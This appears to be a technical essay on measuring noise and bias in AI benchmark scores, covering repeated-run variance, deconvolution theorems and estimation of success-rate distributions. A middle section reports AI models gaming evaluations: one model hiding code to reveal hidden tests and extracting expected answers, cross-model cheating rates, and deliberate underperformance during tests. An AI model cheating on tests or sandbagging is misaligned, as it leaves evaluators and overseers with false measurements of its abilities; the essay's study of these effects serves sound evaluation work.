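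In these comparisons, randomness in the models' answers usually caused more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from random answers. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large for two models trained from the same starting point. Averaging 36 answers per question for those two models would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer. But the split changes with the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions caused more of the noise at a temperature of 0.2 and random answers caused more at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data cover only tests of correctness, and he did not adjust for related questions.

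Few evaluators can collect 1,000 answers per question, and estimates from only a few answers need a correction. If each question has K answers, the variance of the question averages contains 1/K of the answer noise, which the analyst has to subtract. With two answers per question, this correction gives the covariance of the two answers, as in the derivation above. When Wang used five answers per question and skipped the correction, his estimates of question noise were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding more questions doesn't reduce this error, because every question has the same upward bias.

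Evaluators often measure answer noise by running the whole benchmark several times and taking the variance of the final scores. This ignores information about how the answers to each question vary. Wang simulated 100 questions answered five times each, with every answer equally likely to be right or wrong. The noise estimate from final scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the spread of answers within each question.

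The question-level estimate is valid only if the noise is independent across questions, which can be tested by comparing it with the cruder estimate from final scores. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independent noise gives its final scores a standard deviation of 5 points. If scores from many different days have a standard deviation of 8, something that affects whole runs is adding noise with a standard deviation of about √(64 − 25) = 6.2 points. A server that is slow on some days, making agents run out of time, would have this effect.

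Safety benchmarks add more sources of variation. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested each of six models on each of four safety benchmarks, both by calling the model directly and by running it in three different scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored results. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%.

The 0.5% is an average over single outcomes and hides large effects on particular models. One of the scaffolds, map-reduce, divides a task among several model calls and combines their answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These opposite shifts largely cancel in the scaffold's overall effect and appear only in the interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark. The scaffold also changed the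 test, because it often removed the answer options from the question before passing it on. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two versions also used different scoring methods.

He estimated the reliability of a single safety score combined from all four benchmarks at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The study had tens of thousands of results but only six models and four benchmarks, which limits what it can show about stable differences between models. He concludes that such a composite score can't support deployment decisions.

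An interaction can also look large by chance when there are few models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measures models' preferences with five instruments and estimates how much of the result depends on the particular pairing of model and instrument. To check how much could be chance, it generates artificial data with the same numbers of models, instruments and repeats, in which every instrument measures the same underlying preferences. Any interaction estimated from these data shows how much would appear even if the instruments agreed.

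### Errors that always push the same way

Some errors move the score in the same direction on every repeat. Cheating and leaked test questions usually raise scores, while weak prompting and deliberate underperformance lower them. If such an error adds b points, the average of many repeats approaches X + b.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how large the effect can be. METR (2026) ran the model on its suite of software tasks in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon, at a 50% success rate, depended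 on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The choice of rule changes the estimate more than twentyfold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

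Each rule rests on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Suppose that in ten attempts at a task it succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and assumes that all four attempts would have failed. Counting it as success gives 70% and assumes that all four would have succeeded. Leaving it out gives three out of six, or 50%, and assumes that the model would have succeeded as often as in its honest attempts. This last assumption is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. If detection of cheating is perfect, the success rate without cheating lies between 30% and 70%. A thousand more attempts with the same proportions would not narrow that range.

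Leaving out the cheating also removed all of METR's data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so enormous. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

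*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These may extend the range the suite can measure, but METR will still need a rule for attempts in which the model cheats. METR could instead repeat the test with instructions that discourage cheating. It believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat, so repeating the test this way could show what models do when they cheat less.

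Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because some cheat far more than others. The Center for AI Safety measures cheating with a test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. The rates may differ on other tests. If models differ this much and the cheating goes undetected, the resulting score differences will recur in every rerun, and the covariance formula will include them in the latent variance.

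Leaked questions have a similar effect, since the model can repeat memorised answers in every rerun. It is more useful to repeat the test with new questions that the model can't have seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a testing programme that NIST started in July 2026, which keeps its data from developers for this reason. A lower score on hidden questions is evidence of leakage only if they are no harder than the public ones. Rewording public questions helps less, since a model may still recognise them.

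Weak prompting and tools, which evaluators call weak *elicitation*, lower the score in every repeat. In Wang's example, a model answers each true/false question correctly 60% of the time. Repeating the evaluation and averaging the scores only gives a more precise estimate of 60%. But if the evaluators ask each question many times and take the majority answer, the model gets almost all of them right.

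A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to detect because it can do so consistently. Suppose stronger models hold back more, so that each extra point of latent ability adds only two-thirds of a point to the score. If the latent variance is 36, the covariance between repeats is (2/3)² × 36 = 16. With an independent noise variance of 9, the scores have a variance of 25. These figures match the first example, so an analyst would again report a latent variance of 16 instead of 36. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model would need such awareness to underperform only during tests.

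### When the best result is a lower bound

Evaluators who worry about weak elicitation often try several methods and report the best result. Capability here means the highest success rate that any permitted method could achieve on a given population of tasks. No permitted method's true success rate can exceed the capability, so if the best method tried truly succeeds 40% of the time, the capability is at least 40%. This lower bound also holds for models that underperform on purpose, since holding back can only reduce the success rate.

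A high score can establish that a model has a dangerous skill, but a low score doesn't set an upper bound on the model's ability, because an eleventh method might work after ten have failed. Evidence of safety therefore requires an argument that the evaluators tried about as hard as a capable attacker would, and repeating the same methods can't provide that argument.

The lower bound applies to true success rates, but evaluators see only measured ones. Suppose five methods each have a true rate of 40% and each gets its own 100 attempts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest of the five averages about 46%. If no method could achieve more than 40%, the highest measured rate is usually too high to be a valid lower bound. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the winning method from one set of attempts and measuring it on a fresh set. If the winner succeeds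 in 160 of 400 fresh, independent attempts, the usual formula gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 36%, which selection has not inflated because these attempts played no part in choosing the method.

Fresh attempts don't remove grader errors. A grader's *sensitivity* here is the probability that it marks a true success as a success, and its *false-positive rate* is the probability that it marks a failure as a success. If p is the true success rate, the measured rate averages

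sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

With p = 40%, a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, this comes to 38% + 6% = 44%, above the true rate of 40%. The problem is worse for rare abilities. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the false-positive rate is 2%, the measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

Missed successes only make the lower bound more conservative. With no false positives and a sensitivity of 90%, a true rate of 40% is measured as 36%, and the bound still holds. Evaluators who want a lower bound should therefore choose strict graders, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line. Undetected cheating counts as a false positive, so an automatic test that the model can tamper with is not strict. Where no strict grader exists, evaluators need to estimate the false-positive rate before they can call the best result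 a lower bound. Agreement between graders does not provide that estimate if they make the same mistakes.

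## Recovering the shape of additive noise from repeated scores

Evaluators can estimate the size of the noise from the covariance of two repeats, but not its shape, such as whether it is a steady scatter or an occasional large drop in score. The shape matters because if runs occasionally crash, a low score on a test for dangerous skills is weak evidence of safety, and evaluators should run the test again. Evaluators can learn about the shape from the repeated scores themselves, but this requires the stronger assumption that the noise is independent of the latent value, not merely uncorrelated with it.

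### A calculation by hand

Suppose one model in ten is 10 points stronger than the rest. The latent value, measured from the group's average, is then +9 points with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Suppose also that one run in five partly crashes, which lowers its score by 5 points. The noise, measured from its own average, is then −4 points with probability 0.2 and +1 otherwise.

The *third central moment* is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is positive if the distribution has a long upper tail and negative if it has a long lower one. For the latent values it is 0.1 × 9³ + 0.9 × (−1)³ = 72, and for the noise it is 0.2 × (−4)³ + 0.8 × 1³ = −12. Third central moments of independent variables add, so the scores have a third central moment of 72 − 12 = 60.

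An analyst with one score per model sees only the 60 and can't separate the model's ability from the noise. The distribution of scores would be the same if the distributions of ability and noise were swapped, so that a fifth of the models were weak and a tenth of the runs were inflated.

A second run of every model settles the matter. The analyst subtracts the mean from each score and averages Y₁ × Y₂². Multiplying out gives

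E[Y₁Y₂²] = E[X³] + E[X e₂²]

plus terms that contain an error to the first power, which average zero. If the noise is independent of the latent value, E[X e₂²] is also zero, because the centred X averages zero. The cross-moment then equals the third moment of the latent values. In the example, the pairs of scores contribute as follows:

| Model | Crashes | Scores (Y₁, Y₂) | Probability | Contribution to E[Y₁Y₂²] |
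|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Neither run | 10, 10 | 0.064 | 64.0 |
| Strong | Second run | 10, 5 | 0.016 | 4.0 |
| Strong | First run | 5, 10 | 0.016 | 8.0 |
| Strong | Both runs | 5, 5 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Weak | Neither run | 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0 |
| Weak | One run | 0, −5 or −5, 0 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Weak | Both runs | −5, −5 | 0.036 | −4.5 |

The contributions sum to 72, so the noise accounts for 60 − 72 = −12 and has its long tail on the lower side.

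If both errors have the same distribution, the analyst can also estimate the −12 directly, as the average of ½(Y₁ + Y₂)(Y₁ − Y₂)². Only pairs whose scores differ contribute a nonzero term, which is positive if the pair's mean is above the group's mean and negative if it is below. When the noise is mostly a rare crash, a disagreement means that one of the runs crashed, which lowers the pair's mean. With 100 models, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.7, so −12 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. With 20 models it is about 8.3, and the skew could easily be due to chance.

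### Kotlarski's theorem

Ignacy Kotlarski proved in 1967 that two repeated scores can determine the whole distribution of the latent values and of the noise, not just the first few moments. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) sets out the assumptions. The latent value X and the two scores' errors, e₁ and e₂, must all be independent of one another, and e₁ must average zero. The two errors may have different distributions, so the second score could come from a different grader.

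The proof uses the *characteristic function* of a distribution,

φ_X(t) = E[exp(itX)] = E[cos(tX)] + i E[sin(tX)]

where i is the square root of −1 and t is a frequency. Low frequencies describe the broad shape of the distribution and high frequencies its fine detail. No two distributions have the same characteristic function, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs. For the two scores together, this gives

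ψ(s, t) = E[exp(i(sY₁ + tY₂))] = φ_X(s + t) φ₁(s) φ₂(t)

where φ₁ and φ₂ belong to the two errors. The left side involves only scores, so unlimited data would determine it. The latent distribution follows in four steps:

1. Set s = 0, which leaves φ_X(t) φ₂(t).
2. Differentiate ψ with respect to s and then set s = 0. Since e₁ averages zero, its term drops out and the result is φ_X′(t) φ₂(t).
3. Divide the second result by the first. The noise cancels, leaving φ_X′(t)/φ_X(t), which is the derivative of the logarithm of φ_X(t).
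4. Integrate from 0, where every characteristic function equals 1, and take the exponential.

Written in terms of the scores, the formula is

φ_X(t) = exp ∫₀ᵗ ( i E[Y₁ exp(iuY₂)] / E[exp(iuY₂)] ) du

Dividing either score's characteristic function by φ_X then gives the characteristic function of that score's noise. If the analyst expands the formula in powers of u, the first term contains the covariance E[Y₁Y₂] and the second contains E[Y₁Y₂²], so the hand calculation was the start of this series.

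The division in step 3 fails wherever φ_X or φ₂ is zero, so the classical theorem assumes that the characteristic functions are never zero. Some discrete distributions with finitely many values meet this condition, although *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* describes it as excluding all of them. In the crash example, the size of φ_X never falls below 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and that of the noise's characteristic function never falls below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If half the runs crashed instead of a fifth, the noise would be ±2.5 points with equal probability, and its characteristic function, cos(2.5t), would be zero at regularly spaced values of t. Evdokimov and White published an extension in 2012 that covers this case. It requires that φ₁ and its derivative are never zero at the same frequency and that the zeros of φ₂ are isolated.

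The theorem determines the distributions only up to a constant shift, because the analyst can't detect a bias common to all the scores. Assuming that e₁ averages zero fixes the shift, but the analyst can't use the data to check that assumption. Comparing the average scores gives only an estimate of how far e₂ is biased relative to e₁. Any error that recurs in both repeats is still counted as part of X.

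*A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (Luo, 2026) gives a more visual argument based on large gaps between repeats. In the crash example, the largest possible gap, Y₂ − Y₁, is +5, and it occurs only when the first run crashes and the second doesn't. In those pairs the second score is always the latent value plus 1, so its distribution is the latent distribution moved up by one point. The second score is 10 in a tenth of those pairs and 0 in the rest.

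The gaps alone would not be enough to determine the shape of the noise. They are +5 or −5 with probability 0.16 each and 0 otherwise, and noise that occasionally *added* 4 points would produce the same gaps. The analyst also has to look at where the scores lie when the gap is large.

For noise with no upper or lower limit, a large gap pushes the two errors into opposite tails. Luo proves that if the tails are thinner than those of a normal distribution, in a precise sense, a larger gap determines the second error more exactly. When the noise density is proportional to exp(−e⁴/4), for example, a large gap d puts the second error very close to d/2. With normal noise, the second error also centres on d/2, but its variance around that point stays at half the noise variance however large the gap, so Kotlarski's formula covers this case but Luo's argument doesn't.

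Luo's main result concerns data that include only some of the ranked measurements, as in auctions where only the highest bids are recorded. Evaluation data would have this form if developers ran each model ten times and published only the best two scores. Ranked errors depend on one another, so Kotlarski's factorisation no longer holds. Luo shows that two ranked scores still identify both distributions if the errors all have the same distribution with thin enough tails, and if the analyst knows how many runs there were and which ranks were published. Luo does not develop an estimator for this case.

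### From the formula to an estimate

Recovering the distribution of latent values from that of latent values plus noise is called *deconvolution*. Li and Vuong turned Kotlarski's formula into a deconvolution estimator in 1998, and Comte and Kappus (2014), in *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors*, improved it. The data consist of n units, each measured twice. The units can be models or, for a single model, tasks that graders mark on a fine scale. Li and Vuong's procedure is:

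1. At each frequency u on a grid, average exp(iuY₂) over the units, and also average iY₁ exp(iuY₂).
2. Divide the second average by the first, integrate the ratio from 0 to t, and take the exponential. This estimates φ_X(t).
3. Multiply the estimate by a weight K(hu) that shrinks to zero at high frequencies, and convert it back into a density: f(x) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−iux) φ_X(u) K(hu) du.
4. Divide the characteristic function of the scores by the estimate of φ_X, and convert the result in the same way to get the density of the noise.

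The bandwidth h controls the smoothing. A large h discards all but the lowest frequencies and blurs real features together, while a small h keeps frequencies where the estimate is mostly sampling error, which creates spurious bumps.

The denominator in step 2 can come close to zero by chance, so Comte and Kappus raise its size to 1/√n, roughly its sampling error, whenever it falls below that. They also cap the size of the estimated φ_X at 1, since no characteristic function exceeds 1 in size. These changes let them drop Li and Vuong's assumption that the latent values and the noise are both bounded.

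The analyst chooses the bandwidth by cross-validation. This involves setting aside ten units, estimating φ_X from them with very little smoothing, and comparing the result with estimates from the remaining units at each candidate bandwidth. The analyst repeats this for many sets of ten and keeps the bandwidth with the smallest average discrepancy.

Comte and Kappus tested the method on 500 simulated data sets for each setting. The table below covers two settings in which the latent values are normal with variance 1. One has moderate noise, with a variance of about 0.8. The other has heavy noise, a mixture of two normal distributions centred at −2 and +2, with more than five times the variance of the latent values. The errors are squared differences between the estimated and true densities, as a percentage of the error from estimating zero everywhere.

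| Units | Moderate noise, cross-validation | Moderate noise, ideal bandwidth | Heavy noise, cross-validation | Heavy noise, ideal bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

Under heavy noise, increasing the number of units tenfold barely improved the cross-validated estimate, although the ideal bandwidth would have cut the error by more than half. An analyst can't compute the ideal bandwidth without knowing the true density, so the cross-validation columns show what to expect in practice.

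A simpler method works if both errors have the same distribution and it is symmetric about zero. The difference Y₁ − Y₂ then has the characteristic function φ_e(t)², so Delaigle, Hall and Meister (2008), in *On deconvolution with repeated measurements*, estimate the noise as

φ_e(t) = √| average of cos(t(Y₁ − Y₂)) |

They divide the characteristic function of the scores by this estimate and convert the result into a density with smoothing, as before. To choose the bandwidth, they plug the estimated φ_e into an existing formula for known noise. At high frequencies, where the estimate of φ_e starts to fluctuate, they replace it with the curve (1 + At²)^(−B), choosing A and B to match the second and fourth moments of the noise. The practical version of the method therefore has a parametric element, which they designed for small samples.

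In simulations with 50, 100 and 250 units, knowing the true noise distribution improved the results only slightly. The method was also applied to brain-scan measurements taken twice for each of 50 psychiatric patients.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the noise is symmetric. Differences between repeats look symmetric even when the noise is not, so they can't be used to check the assumption. In the crash example, the method would assign no skew to the noise and a skew of 60 to the latent values, instead of the correct 72.

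Delaigle and colleagues considered symmetry a mild condition and avoided Li and Vuong's estimator partly because of its numerical complexity. Comte and Kappus recommend the general method in every case, since analysts who don't know the noise can't know that it is symmetric. Their simulations suggest that this loses little accuracy. With symmetric noise much smoother than the latent density, their method had an error of 0.10 at 100 units, against 0.25 for a method designed for symmetric noise. In other settings the two were about equal. The general method is the safer default for AI evaluations, because crashes, time limits and cheating each push scores in only one direction.

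### Weaker assumptions

Later work removed the condition on zeros altogether. Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024), in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise*, assume that the latent value and the two errors are independent of one another and that extreme latent values are sufficiently rare. Formally, there must be constants a, b and ρ such that

E[exp(λX)] ≤ a exp(b|λ|^ρ) for every λ

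Any bounded latent value satisfies this condition with ρ = 1, and a normally distributed one satisfies it with ρ = 2. The noise can have any distribution. Two repeats then identify the distributions of the latent value and the noise up to a constant shift.

The condition on the tails makes φ_X so regular that its values on any small interval around zero determine it everywhere. Every characteristic function is close to 1 near zero, so the analyst can work there and ignore any zeros further out. But extending a function from a small interval magnifies errors, so the estimate improves very slowly with more data.

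Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues report surprisingly good results with 500 units. One of their noise distributions was −1 half the time and spread evenly between −1 and 3 otherwise, which violates the classical condition. However, they picked the tuning values by hand, knowing the true answer, and started the numerical search from the true characteristic function. They acknowledge that nobody could do this with real data. The simulations therefore show that a good solution exists near the truth, but they don't show that an analyst would find it.

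Even with these advantages, the method was not always more accurate than Comte and Kappus's. With 1,000 units and ideal tuning for both methods, its error was about a twentieth of theirs under the heavy noise in the table above. For latent values with a longer tail (a gamma distribution), which its theory doesn't cover, its error was two and a half times theirs.

Exact repeats are not always necessary. Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy (2020), in *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals*, consider measurements of two different but related quantities:

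Y₁ = X₁ + e₁ and Y₂ = X₂ + e₂

X₁ and X₂ could be a model's latent scores in mathematics and programming. The errors must be independent of each other and of the latent values, but they can have any distribution. Noise can be separated from ability because the abilities are related and the errors are not. The theorem requires the latent values to have lighter tails than a normal distribution. With normal latent values, the separation can fail because the covariance of two jointly normal scores doesn't determine how much of each score's variance is noise.

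X₁ and X₂ must also be dependent. If each takes only two values, any dependence is enough. In general, X₁ must also have no additive part that is independent of both X₂ and the rest of X₁. For example, if some mathematical skill adds to the score but is unrelated to programming or to the rest of mathematical skill, the method can't distinguish it from measurement noise in the mathematics test. An evaluator who used two benchmarks instead of two repeats could therefore mistake specialised ability for error.

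### Why smooth noise makes recovery slow

Noise multiplies the characteristic function of the latent values by φ_e(t), and deconvolution divides by it again. At high frequencies φ_e(t) is usually tiny, so the division magnifies sampling error. An average of exp(itY) over n units has a sampling error of about 1/√n. For normal noise with standard deviation σ,

φ_e(t) = exp(−σ²t²/2)

The magnified error reaches 1, the largest value a characteristic function can take, when σ²t² = ln n. Beyond that frequency the estimate is worthless. A frequency of t corresponds to features 2π/t apart, so this roughly limits how close two peaks in the latent distribution can be before they blur into one.

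Noise with sharper features is easier to remove. The Laplace distribution has a pointed peak, and its characteristic function shrinks only like 1/t². For noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the approximate limits are:

| Units | Normal noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 30,000 | 5.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 3,000,000 | 4.9 points | 0.3 points |

These limits assume that the analyst already knows the noise distribution. Halving the limit for normal noise requires doubling t, which raises the required number of units to its fourth power. An analyst who started with 300 tasks would need about 8 billion.

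The formal results agree with this rough calculation. Delaigle and colleagues show that with normal noise, the mean squared error of the estimated density at a point falls only as 1/(ln n)^(β−1), where β describes how smooth the latent density is. With β = 2, which allows a density with a sharp corner, going from 300 to 30,000 tasks reduces this error by about 45%, compared with 99% for the mean squared error of an ordinary average. The rate is so slow that estimating the noise from repeats makes it no worse. Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues prove that for bounded latent values and noise of unknown shape, no method can guarantee better than a logarithmic rate.

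Faster rates require further assumptions. In *Denoising Data with Measurement Error Using a Reproducing Kernel-Based Diffusion Model*, Yi, Matabuena and colleagues (2025) adapt the technique behind AI image generators to remove noise from data, and prove that the error falls like a power of n. They place additional conditions on the latent distribution and assume normal noise, mainly with a known variance, so an evaluator who doesn't know the noise distribution can't rely on this guarantee.

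For a suite of a few hundred tasks, the analyst can estimate the variances and perhaps the skew, since errors in moments shrink like 1/√n. The analyst may also be able to recover the broad outline of the latent distribution when the noise is modest. A claim that a model's tasks fall into two clusters 5 points apart would not be credible if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3. The share of tasks above a sharp threshold is also hard to estimate, though less so.

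Adding repeats helps much more than adding tasks. Averaging four runs per task halves the standard deviation of the noise, which lowers the limit from 7.9 points to about 4. This takes 1,200 attempts, compared with 8 billion by adding tasks. Delaigle and colleagues found the opposite in their simulations, where measuring many units twice gave lower error than measuring half as many units four times. With 500 measurements in total and normal noise, the median error was 0.0142 with two repeats and 0.0155 with four. But their estimator treats every measurement separately, so it gains nothing from averaging the repeats of one unit.

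It is unclear whether any published AI evaluation has used these estimators. The studies of AI noise by Messing, Wang, and Zhu and colleagues divide up variances but don't estimate the shape of the noise. The applications in the deconvolution papers come from auctions, wages and medicine. An AI evaluator who wants to use the method should first simulate data with the planned number of tasks and a realistic noise distribution, then check whether the estimate recovers that distribution.

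### When the noise depends on the latent value

The additive model with independent noise can't hold exactly for scores between 0 and 100%. If latent values range from 5% to 95%, independent noise can never exceed 5 points in either direction, since a larger error would push some scores outside the scale. If some latent values equal 100%, the noise can never be positive, and because it averages zero it must always be zero. Real noise is wider in the middle of the scale than at the ends. The model may still be a reasonable approximation if all the scores are far from 0 and 100%.

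Ignoring the dependence can create a skew that doesn't exist. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on half the tasks and 90% of the time on the other half, and each score is the percentage of five attempts that succeed. The latent distribution is symmetric, so its third central moment is zero. The noise variance is 500 for the harder tasks and 180 for the easier ones. Since the latent values lie 20 points either side of their mean, the term that independence was supposed to remove is

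E[X e₂²] = ½(−20 × 500 + 20 × 180) = −3,200

The cross-moment is therefore −3,200 as well, and the analyst would report a lower tail that isn't there.

Two repeats can't always reveal the mistake. In the crash example, the third moment of the scores was 60 and the cross-moment was 72. Symmetric noise that is larger for weak models would give the same two figures if E[X e₂²] were −6 and the latent values had a third moment of 78. A third repeat separates the two explanations. If the errors average zero at every latent value and are independent of one another once the latent value is given, then

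E[Y₁Y₂Y₃] = E[X³]

even when the size of the noise varies. The result would be 72 if the noise is independent and skewed, and 78 if it is symmetric and larger for weak models.

Some analysts change the scale instead, for example by converting each percentage into the logarithm of the odds of success. This removes the limits, but scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite value on the new scale. Also, noise that averages zero on the percentage scale generally doesn't average zero after the conversion.

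Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, deal with the dependence directly by letting the whole noise distribution change with the latent value. In terms of repeated scores, their approach requires that:

- there are three measurements, independent of one another once the latent value is given;
- some measure of the noise's centre, such as its mean, median or mode, is zero at every latent value;
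- different distributions of latent values always produce different distributions of scores;
- the third measurement behaves differently at different latent values, although it can be a crude indicator.

A version with four latent levels and four bands of scores shows how this works. Let M be the table of probabilities for each combination of bands of Y₁ and Y₂. Let M_y be the same table restricted to units whose third score falls in band y, without rescaling. Conditional independence implies

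M_y M⁻¹ = A D_y A⁻¹

Each column of A is the distribution of Y₁ at one latent level, and D_y is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities that Y₃ falls in band y at each level. The columns of A are the eigenvectors of the matrix on the left, which the analyst can compute from the scores. The calculation doesn't determine which column belongs to which level, so the analyst matches them using the condition on the centre of the noise. Hu and Schennach carry out the same decomposition for continuous variables, with an integral operator in place of the matrix.

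The choice of centre for the noise determines what a model's latent value means. If the noise has a mean of zero, the latent value is the model's average score, including the average loss from crashes. Setting the mode to zero instead makes it the model's most common score, which is 1 point higher in the crash example because most runs don't crash. An evaluator who regards crashes as a fault of the test should prefer the mode.

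Hu and Schennach's method requires that different latent distributions produce different score distributions, which is hard to meet when scores are coarse. A count of successes in five attempts has only six possible values, so very different distributions of success rates can produce the same distribution of scores, and the method can't recover a continuous distribution from such counts.

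## Estimating the spread of success rates from pass and fail counts

On pass/fail tasks the noise depends on the latent value, which rules out the simplest deconvolution methods. But such tasks also have an advantage. If a model solves a task with a fixed probability p and its attempts are independent, the number of successes C in n attempts follows the binomial distribution:

P(C = c) = (n choose c) pᶜ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

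The analyst therefore knows exactly how the noise behaves at every value of p, but doesn't know the success-rate distribution, F, which describes how p varies across tasks. F matters because very different distributions can produce the same average score. A model that scores 50% may solve every task half the time, so a few retries will solve almost all of them. Or it may always solve half the tasks and never the other half, so retries are useless.

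### Why raw frequencies are too spread out

The obvious estimate of a task's success rate is its raw frequency, C/n, the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and the model attempts each one five times. It will fail all five attempts on about 16% of tasks and pass all five on another 16%. Using raw frequencies, we would estimate that about a third of the tasks have success rates of 0 or 1, although none do.

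As with Wang's question averages, the variance of the raw frequencies includes 1/n of the answer noise, however many tasks there are. Here that adds 0.2 × 0.8/5 = 0.032 to a true variance of 0.09. The extra spread also distorts forecasts about retries. Plugging the raw frequencies into the formula for pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, gives 81.3%, but the true value is 94.6%. Most of the shortfall comes from tasks that failed all five attempts by bad luck and so have an estimated success rate of zero.

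The counts for all the tasks together contain the information needed to correct this. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large number of coins, each flipped twice. A quarter show two heads, a quarter show two tails and half show one of each. The raw frequencies are 0, 0.5 and 1, but almost every coin must be nearly fair, including most of those that landed heads twice. This is because the average rate is 0.5, and any real variation between the coins would have produced more matching pairs.

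### Fitting a distribution of any shape

The *non-parametric maximum likelihood estimator* finds the success-rate distribution that makes the observed counts most probable, without assuming a shape for it. It works as follows:

1. Count the tasks with each number of successes. Five attempts per task give six totals, N₀ to N₅.
2. Lay a fine grid of candidate success rates g₁, g₂, … from 0 to 1, and give each an unknown weight wⱼ. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1.
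3. Compute the binomial probability b_c(gⱼ) of each count c at each grid point. The predicted share of tasks with c successes is then f_c = Σⱼ wⱼ b_c(gⱼ).
4. Find the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, Σ_c N_c log f_c.

The *EM algorithm* (expectation–maximisation) is a simple way to carry out the last step. It starts with equal weights and divides each task among the grid points in proportion to wⱼ b_c(gⱼ). On a grid with only the points 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it first assigns 68% of a task with one success in five to 0.1, 32% to 0.5 and 0.1% to 0.9. Each grid point's new weight is its average share over all tasks, and the algorithm repeats until the weights settle. The log-likelihood has no local peaks below its maximum, so convex optimisation software reaches the same maximum, usually faster.

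The answer is typically a few isolated spikes, even when the true distribution is smooth. At the maximum, shifting a little weight to any success rate p can't improve the fit. Writing h_c for the observed share of tasks with c successes, this means that

D(p) = Σ_c (h_c/f_c) b_c(p) ≤ 1 for every p

with equality wherever the estimate has weight. D is a polynomial of degree at most n, so unless it is constant it can touch its ceiling at no more than n/2 + 1 points. Five attempts per task therefore allow at most three spikes, though on a grid a spike may be split between neighbouring points. An evaluator shouldn't read the spikes as three kinds of task.

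D is constant when the fitted shares match the observed ones exactly. Many distributions, smooth and spiky, then fit equally well, and the software returns one of them. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that the observed shares very often can't be matched. Suppose that among 100 tasks attempted twice, 20 have no success, 60 have one and 20 have two. The probability of exactly one success in two attempts is at most one half at any success rate, so no mixture of rates predicts more than 50 such tasks. The estimator returns the closest possible fit, a single spike at 0.5.

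### How accurate the estimate can be

Both papers measure accuracy by the *earth mover's distance*, which is the average distance that probability must be moved to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. If every task has a success rate of 0.5, an estimate that puts them all at 0.45 is off by 0.05, and one that puts half at 0 and half at 1 is off by 0.5.

Tian and colleagues don't maximise the likelihood. They estimate the moments of F, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on. The estimate of the k-th moment is the average over tasks of

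(C choose k)/(n choose k)

which is the share of all groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. They then use linear programming to find weights on a grid whose moments come close to these estimates. With enough tasks, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the error of raw frequencies shrinks only like 1/√n however many tasks there are. They also prove that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4n). For five attempts per task this is 5 percentage points.

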